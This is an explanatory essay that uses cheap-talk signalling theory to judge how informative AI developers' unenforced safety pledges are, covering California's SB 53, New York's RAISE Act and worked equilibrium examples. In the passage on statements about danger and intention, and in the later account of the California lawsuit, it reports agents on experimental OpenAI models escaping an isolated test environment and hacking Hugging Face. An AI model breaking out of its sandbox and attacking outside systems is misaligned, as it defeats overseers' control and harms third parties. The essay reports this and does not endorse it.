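# When AI developers' unenforced safety statements carry information

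## Safety pledges and what makes a statement cheap talk

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The main part of a framework is usually a set of capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as giving expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. The framework ties each threshold to safeguards or restraint, such as tighter security around the model or a delay to its release until better protections exist.

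Frameworks began as voluntary documents. When California's legislators regulated the field in 2025, they recorded that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. This finding is in the act's preamble, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Developers have also made a larger body of looser statements, including essays by chief executives, goals on company websites, and joint declarations. Many of these are pledges, meaning public statements by a developer about its own future conduct, and for most of their short history nobody outside the company could enforce them.

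A company that intends to be careful will promise to be, but one with no such intention can publish the same pledge just as easily, enjoy whatever goodwill it brings, and drop it when it becomes inconvenient. If both companies make the same pledge, a listener learns nothing from it.

### Why costless words can still matter

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that a speaker has a selfish reason to be accurate when a misled listener would do something that also hurts the speaker. Talk has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, but listeners act on what they hear, and their actions affect everyone's payoffs, including the speaker's. Farrell and Rabin rejected both of the views economists have tended to take: that listeners should ignore talk because speakers have no incentive to make it true, and that people who can communicate will reach an efficient outcome. They thought the first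 view rested on a verbal confusion between having no direct effect on payoffs and having no effect at all.

Their opening example is a firm, Rayco, which must place a new employee, Sally, in one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco doesn't and gives each possibility a 50% chance. The demanding job suits someone of high ability, who would get bored in the undemanding job and do it badly, so that job suits someone of low ability. Each cell lists Sally's payoff first and Rayco's second.

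| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally has no reason to lie. If her ability is low and she claims otherwise, she gets a job that overwhelms her and a payoff of 0, when honesty would have brought her 1. So she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. Without the conversation, Rayco would give Sally the undemanding job whatever her ability, because that job would earn it 1.5 on average and the demanding job only 0.5. The conversation raises Rayco's average payoff from 1.5 to 2 and Sally's from 0.5 to 1.5, even though Sally gives up nothing by speaking.

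Suppose instead that the demanding job pays better and Rayco finds performance hard to monitor, so that a low-ability Sally would get 2 from it rather than 0, with the other payoffs unchanged. Sally will now claim high ability whether or not she has it. Rayco can work this out, so it disregards the claim and gives her the undemanding job. A high-ability Sally therefore gets 0 despite telling the truth, because she can't set herself apart by talk alone.

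Sceptics about safety pledges are in effect saying that a careless company wants the same trust and light regulation that a careful one gets, so it makes the same promises. That may well be right for some pledges, but it is a claim about what developers want, and it needs evidence beyond the fact that promises are easy to make. Farrell and Rabin also note that when the interests of speaker and listener partly agree, the speaker can still convey imprecise information.

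### Cheap talk and its alternatives

The hiring example has the same parts as the general theory set out in Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007). A speaker has private information, which the theory represents as a single variable called the speaker's type. The listener starts with probabilities over the possible types, hears a message, and chooses an action. For a frontier developer, the type might be how dangerous its newest model is, or how careful the company intends to be. The listener might be a regulator deciding whether to inspect, an engineer deciding where to work, or a rival deciding how fast to go.

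An equilibrium is a pattern of speaking and responding from which neither side gains by departing alone. Sobel's version has three conditions. Each type of speaker sends only the messages that serve it best, given how the listener will respond. The listener chooses the best action given what it believes after each message. Those beliefs must match how the different types actually speak. In cheap talk, one pattern always meets these conditions: the speaker sends messages unrelated to the facts, and the listener ignores them. Game theorists call this the babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin regard it as absurd in cases like the first hiring game, since people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Still, because this equilibrium always exists, good incentives make communication possible but don't guarantee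 it.

Farrell and Rabin define cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect the listener's beliefs. A message is costless if it affects the speaker's payoff only through the listener's reaction. A statement that lacks one of these three properties may persuade for a different reason, which is easy to mistake for the effect of the developer's words alone.

A costly signal persuades because it would cost a speaker of the wrong type too much to send. In the classic case, which Sobel takes from the economist Michael Spence, able workers acquire education that less able workers would find too burdensome, and employers pay more for it even if it teaches nothing useful. The signal has to cost more for the type that wants to pretend. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 10 to any developer, and that holding back a finished model for six months costs a careless developer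 14 but a careful one only 6, since the careful one also values the lower risk. Only the careful developer will wait, so waiting identifies it. If the delay cost both of them 6, both would wait and outsiders would learn nothing, however large the sacrifice looked. Such signals are also wasteful, because the careful developer gives up 6 to establish something that would have cost nothing if outsiders could see it directly.

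Checkable disclosure differs from cheap talk because the evidence limits what the speaker can claim. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show by playing that she plays at least that well, but she cannot show that she plays no better. If speakers cannot lie and all want listeners to think well of them, listeners can draw conclusions from silence. The developer with the best safety results publishes them. Listeners then infer that a silent developer has something worse than the best, so the next best publishes too, and so on down the ranking. The argument holds only if listeners know that the results exist and agree on what counts as good, and neither is assured for tests of AI models. A safety claim still counts as checkable disclosure if an outside evaluator can repeat the tests behind it. If nobody outside the developer may see the tests, the claim is cheap talk, however technical its wording.

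A binding contract changes the speaker's payoffs after the promise. If a court will order damages for a breach, even a developer that cares nothing for safety has a reason to comply, as long as the damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them exceed the profit from breaking the promise. The listener can therefore expect compliance without knowing whether the developer cares about safety. For the same reason, the listener learns little about the developer's character from seeing the contract kept.

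### How far a pledge should move a listener

A cheap-talk safety statement is informative only if some types of developer make it more often than others. We can calculate how informative it is by comparing how often each type makes it.

Take 200 developers, of which 100 are careful and 100 careless, and suppose that 90% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones would issue a certain pledge. An outsider who cannot tell them apart begins with a 50% belief that any given developer is careful. The group will produce 150 pledges, 90 of them from careful developers. On hearing the pledge the outsider should therefore move from 50% to 90/150, or 60%. Written with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

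P(careful, given the pledge) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

The result depends on the ratio of the two rates, 90 to 60, or 1.5. The pledge multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by 1.5, whatever those odds were before. A listener who began at 20% would move to about 27%. If the rates were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the pledge should not change anyone's opinion. If careless developers were more likely to pledge than careful ones, perhaps because they have more to cover up, the pledge should lower the listener's opinion.

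In this example, silence is more informative than a pledge. Of the 50 developers that stay quiet, 10 are careful and 40 are careless, so the outsider's belief that a quiet developer is careful falls from 50% to 20%. When nearly every developer makes a pledge, its absence is much stronger evidence than its presence. Once every large developer publishes a safety framework, outsiders learn almost nothing about a company from the fact that it has one. Any remaining information is in the contents, such as a threshold that one company names and another leaves out, or a safeguard that only one of them promises.

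A move from 50% to 60% is modest, and whether it matters depends on the decision. A regulator who would waive an inspection only at 80% confidence should inspect with or without the pledge, but an investor choosing between two otherwise similar companies might reasonably choose based on a difference of 10 percentage points. A developer that makes the same promise in three speeches does not provide three independent pieces of evidence, because whatever led it to make the promise once probably also led it to repeat it.

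The 90% and the 60% are assumptions, and justifying them is the hard part of the theory. Speaking is free and might win careless developers some trust, so there must be a reason that 40 in 100 of them stay quiet. They might dislike the scrutiny that follows a promise, fear that their own staff would take it seriously, or want customers who prefer speed to think of them as fast. Without some such reason, all the careless developers will speak, the ratio will fall to 1 or below, and the pledge will be worthless. Anyone who claims that an unenforced pledge is informative therefore needs to explain why a developer that did not mean it would have stayed quiet.

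### What a pledge can be about

In that example, "careful" combined a developer's beliefs about danger, its intentions, and its values. If a developer promises not to release any model able to help with bioweapons until certain safeguards are ready, an outsider might conclude that the company believes such a model is coming, and so learn something about the danger. The promise might also suggest that the company intends to hold the model back, or how much revenue it would give up for safety. A developer can be truthful about one of these and misleading about another. It may sincerely think the danger is grave but keep building because it expects a rival to do so otherwise. Or it may honestly intend to wait, then find, once a competitor's product is on sale, that it values waiting less than it had thought.

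After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI made both a statement about danger and a statement of intention. Agents running on its experimental models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls. This statement about danger reflects badly on OpenAI's own test environment. OpenAI also said that it was putting significantly more resources into catching misaligned behaviour sooner. An outsider who believes OpenAI's statement about the danger has only some reason to expect it to follow through on that intention.

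Later incidents and outside evaluations can confirm a claim about a model's danger, but only a developer's conduct can confirm its stated intentions. That conduct is strong evidence of the developer's values only when keeping a promise requires a sacrifice. Promises also raise a difficulty that claims of fact do not. A developer's wish to keep a promise may change once others have acted on it, whereas a model's danger doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the developer. Farrell and Rabin therefore have listeners ask whether the speaker would still want to keep a promise after they had believed it.

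### How cheap the real statements are

Few public statements by a large company are pure cheap talk, so it makes more sense to rank them by degree than to sort them into two categories. General statements of purpose come closest to cheap talk. The Los Angeles Times recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote on the company's website that its "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". No observation could show a sentence like that to be false. A chief executive's essay may also contain more specific claims, about what the next model can do or what the company has decided. These are further from cheap talk because the author can be embarrassed if they turn out to be false.

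A published goal to spend "significantly more" leaves outsiders little to check, while critics can quote a goal with a sum and a date once the date passes. A company can miss either kind of goal without breaking a promise that a court would ordinarily enforce. Signing a pledge jointly does not by itself make it enforceable. In September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on "robust internal controls", but its standards are voluntary, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The ceremony may make it more awkward for the companies to back out later, but it adds no penalty for doing so.

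Misleading safety statements carry the most legal risk in securities filings, such as Anthropic's. A company that misleads investors about something material to the value of its shares risks shareholder lawsuits and regulatory action, so its lawyers check each sentence for that risk. But this liability covers only what investors would care about, and a company can avoid it by warning in the filing that its safety policies may change.

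Developers used to be able to break their safety frameworks almost as freely as they could miss their published goals. Since 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect, the largest developers have faced considerably greater consequences for breaking theirs.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act enforce

The California act, SB 53, applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage,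 in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing such risks. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the company sets capability thresholds, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must summarise its risk assessments in a public report with each new model. It must also send summaries on internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule, and report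 critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days.

The act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it, and bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A large developer that breaches any of these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption.

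A framework under SB 53 is no longer cheap talk in the strict sense, since breaking it can cost the developer money. But the act prescribes only the topics a framework must cover. The developer decides where to set a threshold and what must happen when a model crosses it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. A developer may also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so the state enforces only the current version.

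SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. If a developer puts its chance of losing a case at one half, the expected fine for a single violation is at most $500,000, and releasing a leading model a few weeks early could easily be worth more than that. Fines for several violations would add up, and the publicity from a lawsuit might hurt the developer more than the fine. Even so, the law probably does more to discourage false statements than to stop companies from breaking their promises when they have strong commercial reasons to do so. It may also give developers a motive to make their frameworks vaguer and put their bolder promises in blog posts, because they can be fined for breaking a precise promise in a framework.

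The law also covers some statements in blog posts. The ban on misleading statements applies to what a developer says about catastrophic risk anywhere, and California can also use older statutes. On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, in a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. As part of the case, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled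 on the allegations. If the state wins, voluntary assurances about present practice will have carried more legal risk than they appeared to when OpenAI gave them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a heavily amended version in March 2026, which the law firm Cooley compared with California's law in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The framework duties and the definition of catastrophic risk come from California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The amendments removed an annual independent audit and a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, both of which would have bound developers regardless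 of what their frameworks contained. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California may go further. In November 2026 the Governor published recommendations, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down, but none of these is law. For now, the class of unenforced statements is smaller than in 2025 but still large. It includes the frameworks of developers below the revenue threshold, promises about harms too small to count as catastrophic, declarations of purpose, and most goals for the future. It also includes any assurance in an essay or interview that a company will never weaken its framework, because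 SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons.

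## How much a speaker can convey when interests partly agree

Sally could tell Rayco everything when their interests matched, and nothing once the demanding job paid her more regardless of her ability. A developer is probably somewhere in between. It doesn't want its model to cause a disaster, but it would like somewhat less restriction than a fully informed public would choose. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the standard treatment of this case, shows that such a speaker can convey which of several ranges the truth lies in, but not exactly where, and that the listener learns less as the two sides' interests move apart.

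Suppose the danger of a new model is a number t between 0 and 1, where 0 is harmless and 1 is the worst case anyone thinks possible. The developer knows t. The listener, say a regulator, knows only that every value is equally likely. The developer sends a message, which costs it nothing, and the regulator then chooses a level of restriction, a. The regulator wants restriction to equal danger. The developer wants it lower by a fixed amount b, called the bias, perhaps because restriction costs it revenue. Each side loses the square of the distance between the restriction it gets and the restriction it wants:

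regulator's payoff = −(a − t)²

developer's payoff = −(a − (t − b))²

(Crawford and Sobel's own speaker wants a higher action than the listener does. Turning the scale round changes the direction of the results but nothing else.)

The developer and the regulator share an interest in restricting more dangerous models more. With a bias of 0.05, a developer whose model has a danger of 0.90 wants a restriction of 0.85 and would be almost as unhappy as the regulator with 0.20. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) gives a parallel in which a sales agent forecasts demand for his manager, who will use the forecast to set the agent's quota. The agent would like a quota slightly lower than the manager would choose, because it would be easier to beat, but not a very low one, which would make him expendable in a layoff.

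### Why exact honesty unravels

If the regulator believes every report, a developer at 0.60 will report 0.55, because 0.55 is the restriction it wants. Once the regulator notices the understatement and starts adding 0.05 to each report, the developer reports 0.50. The regulator then adds 0.10, and so on until developers can't report a lower number. Replacing the numbers with a cleverer code wouldn't help, because a developer at 0.60 would rather use whatever words exactly identify a developer at 0.55 than the words that identify itself. So exact honesty is not an equilibrium for any bias above zero.

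A developer can sometimes credibly report a broad category of danger when it could not credibly report an exact figure, because broad categories rule out small understatements. If the developer can say only that the danger is "lower" or "higher", understating it moves the regulator's response a long way, possibly to a level too lenient even for the developer. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the speaker divides the scale into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth, a pattern known as a partition equilibrium. They also proved that the number of ranges has a maximum, and that an equilibrium exists for every number up to that maximum. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

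### Where the ranges divide

The boundaries of the ranges are t₀, t₁, t₂, ..., t_N, where t₀ = 0, t_N = 1 and N is the number of messages. When the regulator hears that the danger lies between two boundaries, it chooses the midpoint, which minimises its average squared error because all values in the range are equally likely.

Now take a developer whose danger falls exactly on the boundary tᵢ. It must be indifferent between the message for the range below and the message for the range above. If it preferred the milder message, developers with slightly more dangerous models would prefer it too, and the boundary would not hold. With squared losses, indifference means that the developer's ideal restriction, tᵢ − b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

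tᵢ − b = ½ × [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Multiplying by 4 and collecting terms gives

(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) − 4b

Each range is therefore narrower by 4b than the range just below it. If the top range has width w, the next one down has width w + 4b, the one below that w + 8b, and so on. Together the N ranges must fill the whole scale:

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. For two messages the condition is 4b < 1, so once the bias reaches 1/4 the developer cannot convey anything. No division into ranges would then give it a reason to use the words honestly, even though a developer with a bias of 1/4 largely agrees with the regulator and still wants a restriction of 0.75 on the most dangerous model and none on a harmless one.

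### A worked case

If the bias b is 0.05, the developer can use at most three messages, because 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, and it is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four. The top range has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the next two ranges down have widths of about 0.33 and 0.53.

| Message | Danger it covers | Regulator's response | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
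| Reassurance | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Moderate warning | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grave warning | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

A developer facing a danger level of 0.50 wants a restriction of 0.45. The response to the reassuring message is 0.18 away from that and the response to the moderate warning is 0.25 away, so the developer reassures. A developer facing a danger level of 0.55 wants a restriction of 0.50, which is 0.23 away from the response to reassurance and 0.20 away from the response to the moderate warning. It therefore issues the warning and accepts more restriction than the danger justifies, because the only milder response is further from what it wants.

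Without communication, the regulator would choose 0.50 every time, and its average squared error would be the variance of the uniform distribution, 1/12 or about 0.083. With three messages, the error falls to about 0.016, so free, unverifiable messages remove about four-fifths of the regulator's uncertainty. The developer's average loss also falls, from about 0.086 to 0.018.

The benefit shrinks quickly as the bias grows. The same formulas give these results when the developer uses as many messages as its bias allows.

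| Bias | Most messages possible | Mildest message covers | Gravest message covers | Regulator's remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.98 to 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.87 to 1 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | none | 0.083 |

A speaker who wants leniency can therefore be more precise when warning than when reassuring. The regulator has good reason to suspect a claim of safety, because the developer would want it believed whether or not it were true, so only a very broad claim is credible. A warning runs against the developer's interest, so it can be more specific before a developer is tempted to misuse it. Even at a bias of 0.01, the most reassuring credible statement is that the danger lies somewhere in the bottom quarter of the scale. At 0.20, it is only that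 the danger is not in the top tenth, which lowers the regulator's response from 0.50 to just 0.45.

Developers whose models are safe bear much of the burden. With a bias of 0.05, a developer whose model has a danger level of 0.05 receives a restriction of 0.27. Nothing it says can reduce that restriction, because developers at 0.40 would say the same thing. It therefore has a reason to offer evidence that outsiders can check. Published capability thresholds also sort danger into ranges, though developers may have other reasons for making those ranges broad.

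### Which equilibrium to expect

These figures assume that the developer and the regulator settle on the most informative equilibrium, but they could settle on a less informative one. With a bias of 0.05, there is also an equilibrium with two messages, divided at 0.60, which leaves the regulator with a variance of about 0.023. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the regulator chooses 0.50 whatever it hears. Sobel notes that babbling is possible even when speaker and listener want exactly the same thing. A public that has stopped listening to safety statements could therefore be acting reasonably, even if the developers' interests would allow their statements to be informative.

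Economists usually assume the equilibrium with the most messages because, on average, both sides do best in it. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find this unconvincing. The average is taken before the developer learns how dangerous its model is, but the developer speaks after learning this, when some developers would prefer to be ignored. For example, a developer whose model has a danger level of 0.55 wants a restriction of 0.50. It gets that restriction in the babbling equilibrium, where its statements are ignored, but a restriction of 0.70 in the three-message equilibrium.

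The usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help either. They depend on what a listener should infer from a message that nobody was expected to send, and when talk is free, speakers can use every message at random without changing the outcome, so no message is unexpected. Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993 that listeners should believe a new statement if the speakers it describes, and no others, would gain from being believed. In the worked case, "our danger is below 0.24" passes this test. If the regulator believed it and chose 0.12, developers below 0.24 would prefer that to the usual 0.27, and those above would not. But if the statement became customary, the regulator would infer that a developer still using the older reassurance lay between 0.24 and 0.53, and would respond with 0.39. Developers just above 0.24 would then start making the new claim falsely. Chen and colleagues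 note that when the uniform case has more than one equilibrium, none survives Farrell's test, so the test is too severe to be useful.

An alternative condition, called "no incentive to separate", concerns only the type of speaker that no other type wants to be mistaken for. In this version, that is the developer whose danger is 1. An equilibrium passes if this developer likes the restriction it gets at least as much as the one it would get if the regulator knew the truth. With a bias of 0.05, this developer wants a restriction of 0.95, but a regulator that knew the truth would choose 1.

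| Equilibrium | Response to the most dangerous developer | Distance from what it wants | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.50 | 0.45 | No |
| Two messages | 0.80 | 0.15 | No |
| Three messages | 0.93 | 0.02 | Yes |

Chen and colleagues prove that under a regularity condition, which the uniform case satisfies, only the equilibrium with the most messages passes the test. The intuition is that under babbling, the most dangerous developer is restricted far less than it would like to be, so it wants to raise an alarm. The regulator has good reason to believe that alarm, because every other developer would rather be known for what it is than be mistaken for the most dangerous one.

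They also support the condition by making the model slightly more realistic. In one version, a few speakers always tell the truth and a few listeners always believe what they are told. In another, lying carries a small penalty. As these changes shrink to zero, the equilibria they consider approach only those that satisfy the condition.

Kartik's earlier paper works through the second idea, using a speaker who files a formal report and also makes informal remarks. Falsifying the report takes some effort, because the speaker has to adjust the figures consistently, while the remarks take none. However small that effort is, the equilibria Kartik considers exclude babbling if an informative equilibrium exists. When the effort is very small, speakers of every type file the same slanted report, and the remarks carry all the information. So even if every developer publishes the same reassuring document,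 developers may still be conveying information through what their staff say alongside it.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same equilibrium by assuming that both sides share an ordering of words, so that neither treats "critical" as milder than "high". In its simplest example, the speaker knows whether the state is high or low, the listener must match it, and both get 2 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If neither side can reverse the words, saying "high" in the high state and "low" in the low state never does worse than repeating one word, and does better whenever the listener responds to the message. The speaker should therefore be honest, and the listener should act on the message. In the Crawford–Sobel model the argument takes many rounds, but under the regularity condition it again leads to the equilibrium with the most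 messages. Gordon and colleagues also show that the two sides reach this equilibrium if each repeatedly adjusts to what the other last did.

The result also predicts which words speakers will use. A speaker who wants a higher action uses only the strongest messages available, so exaggeration becomes normal and the listener allows for it. A developer who wants leniency would instead use only the mildest messages. On a ten-grade scale of danger, with a bias of 0.05, it would use only the three mildest grades, and grade three would mean a danger above 0.87. A regulator who knows this convention loses no information, but a newcomer who reads the scale literally would be badly misled.

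These arguments make permanent babbling less plausible, but they don't show that the public now listens as closely as the model allows. The adjustment process needs repeated experience with similar statements, and outsiders have had only a few years of safety frameworks to learn from. A shared understanding of how the words rank is also easier to reach within one company's scale than across several companies.

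### Relaxing the other assumptions

Danger may not be uniformly distributed. If most models are fairly safe, the regulator's response to a message is the average danger within the range, which is no longer the midpoint, so the rule that ranges differ in width by 4b fails. Szalay (2012), in *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders*, extends the analysis to log-concave distributions, which include the uniform and the bell curve. He finds that, for a class of preferences, there is still only one equilibrium for each number of messages.

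The model also assumes that the developer knows the danger, but in practice a developer learns about its AI system by choosing which tests to run. In Pei (2015), *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, the speaker decides what to find out, at a cost, before speaking. A speaker who wants higher actions can then be more precise when recommending high ones, which is the reverse of Crawford and Sobel's pattern. For a developer, this would mean detailed reassurance and vague warnings. The conclusion that reassurance will be coarse therefore holds for a developer that already has the facts, but is less certain for one that can choose not to run tests.

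Danger may also have several dimensions, such as biological and cyber risk, and a speaker can sometimes credibly rank them even when it couldn't credibly say how large each one is. A second speaker can also help. Sobel describes a case in which two speakers know the same facts and report at the same time. If their biases are small enough, both can report honestly, because the listener can respond to conflicting reports in a way that neither speaker would want. Developers could keep one another honest in this way on questions they have all studied, such as how easily users can get round a common type of safeguard, but not on an unreleased model that only one of them has tested.

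Crawford and Sobel's model allows only one message and one response. Sobel notes that further rounds of conversation, or a mediator who passes messages between the parties, can allow other outcomes, some of which may be more informative. A regulator that can ask follow-up questions may therefore learn more than the tables suggest.

### When outsiders do not know the bias

In the worked case, the regulator knows that the bias is 0.05 and can correct for it. Outsiders don't know how far a developer's aims differ from theirs, and that gap may vary between developers. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) studies this problem for financial analysts, some of whom want to inform investors while others have a reason to mislead them. It finds that any uncertainty about an analyst's incentives makes full disclosure impossible, even when the analyst has no bias. Under certain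 conditions, an honest analyst can credibly convey bad news but never good news.

Suppose, for example, that 90 out of 100 developers want exactly what the regulator wants, and the other 10 want as little restriction as possible, whatever the danger. Those 10 will always send whichever message gets the mildest response. Claims of serious danger then come only from the 90 unbiased developers, so the regulator can believe even precise ones. Reassuring claims come from both groups, so the regulator can't trust them as fully.

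In one equilibrium, unbiased developers report their model's exact danger if it is above 0.24. About 22 unbiased developers fall below that threshold, with an average danger of 0.12, and they send the same reassuring message as the 10 biased developers, whose average danger is 0.50. The average danger across everyone sending that message is 0.24, so the regulator responds with a restriction of 0.24. An unbiased developer with a harmless model would prefer no restriction, and the regulator would agree if it knew the facts, but no statement the developer can make gets a restriction below 0.24.

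If q is the share of biased developers, the dividing line is at √q/(1 + √q). Because of the square root, even a few biased developers do disproportionate harm. When 1 developer in 100 is biased, nobody can credibly claim a danger below 0.09, and when half are biased, nobody can credibly claim one below 0.41. The example exaggerates how exact warnings can be, because its biased developers never issue any. Developers with a milder bias would sometimes warn but understate the danger, which would make exact warnings less reliable too. Morgan and Stocken find that speakers then resort to broad categories, like the ratings brokerages commonly use.

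Evidence from stock markets fits the prediction that good news is the least informative. Analysts have a motive to rate a company generously when their own bank has sold that company's shares to investors. Wang, a finance scholar at the University of Illinois at Chicago, found that these analysts' recommendations differed from those of independent analysts only in the "strong buy" category. Their recommendations also performed worse when there was more underlying uncertainty. Frontier developers are in a similar position, since they assess products they also sell, and outsiders know little about the underlying danger.

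The theory also assumes that listeners correct for the bias they suspect, but not all of them do. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) used New York Stock Exchange trading records to compare how large institutions and small investors responded to analysts' recommendations. The institutions showed no unusual reaction to "buy" and sold on "hold", treating it as bad news. Small investors bought on "buy" and did not react to "hold". If the same is true of AI, specialists will discount a developer's reassurance while much of the public takes it literally, so a biased developer can gain from statements that would not fool a regulator.

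When listeners are unsure whether a developer is biased and it expects to speak again, it also has a reputation to protect, which can make its statements less honest. *Analyst Reputation, Communication, & Info Acquisition* builds on the economist Stephen Morris's 2001 finding that experts may hold back a truthful statement for fear of looking biased. A developer with good evidence that its model is safe might overstate the danger or say nothing, because a careless developer would also claim its model is safe. Listeners would then miss some true reassurance and would also have to be more skeptical of warnings.

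## Where developers' and the public's interests in avoiding catastrophe agree and part

The earlier examples assumed a figure for the bias, the gap between the caution a developer wants and the caution a fully informed public would want. Defenders of developers say the gap is small, because a catastrophe would also hurt the people who caused it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), however, notes that the scientists and companies best placed to learn of a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it.

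### The case for a shared interest

The defenders' argument holds only if a catastrophe would badly hurt the developer, its leaders know this, their decisions affect how likely a catastrophe is, and they weigh that likelihood against their gains much as the public would.

*Both eyes open* (2023), a model of competing private regulators for AI, allows for disasters that hurt developers as well as the public. A disaster might provoke a government backlash and a collapse of the whole AI market, and a catastrophic one might endanger the companies' own staff and assets. The premise that developers would suffer too is convincing for human extinction and for accidents that investigators can trace to one company. It is weaker for smaller disasters that can't be traced to one company. For example, a pathogen designed with a model's help could kill 100,000 people on another continent without anyone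 being able to prove which model had helped.

Leaders' public statements support the second premise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. The third premise depends on what rivals would do if one developer held back.

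The fourth premise is the weakest. If a model has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the chief executive and a bus driver each face a 1% chance of death. But success might make the chief executive one of the richest and most powerful people in history, while the bus driver gets better software and perhaps loses a job. They can value their lives equally and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. From the fact that developers would die too, we can infer that they want to avoid catastrophe, but not how large a chance of it they would accept.

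### How much risk each side would accept

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn its developer $50 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost the company everything it has, $1 trillion. A developer that cares only about expected profit will release the model as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 50/1,000, or 5%. Society would gain $200 billion from the release, including the benefits to customers, but would lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe, so its limit is 200/10,000, or 2%.

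| Chance of catastrophe | Developer prefers to | Society prefers the developer to |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Release | Release |
| 2% to 5% | Release | Hold back |
| Above 5% | Hold back | Hold back |

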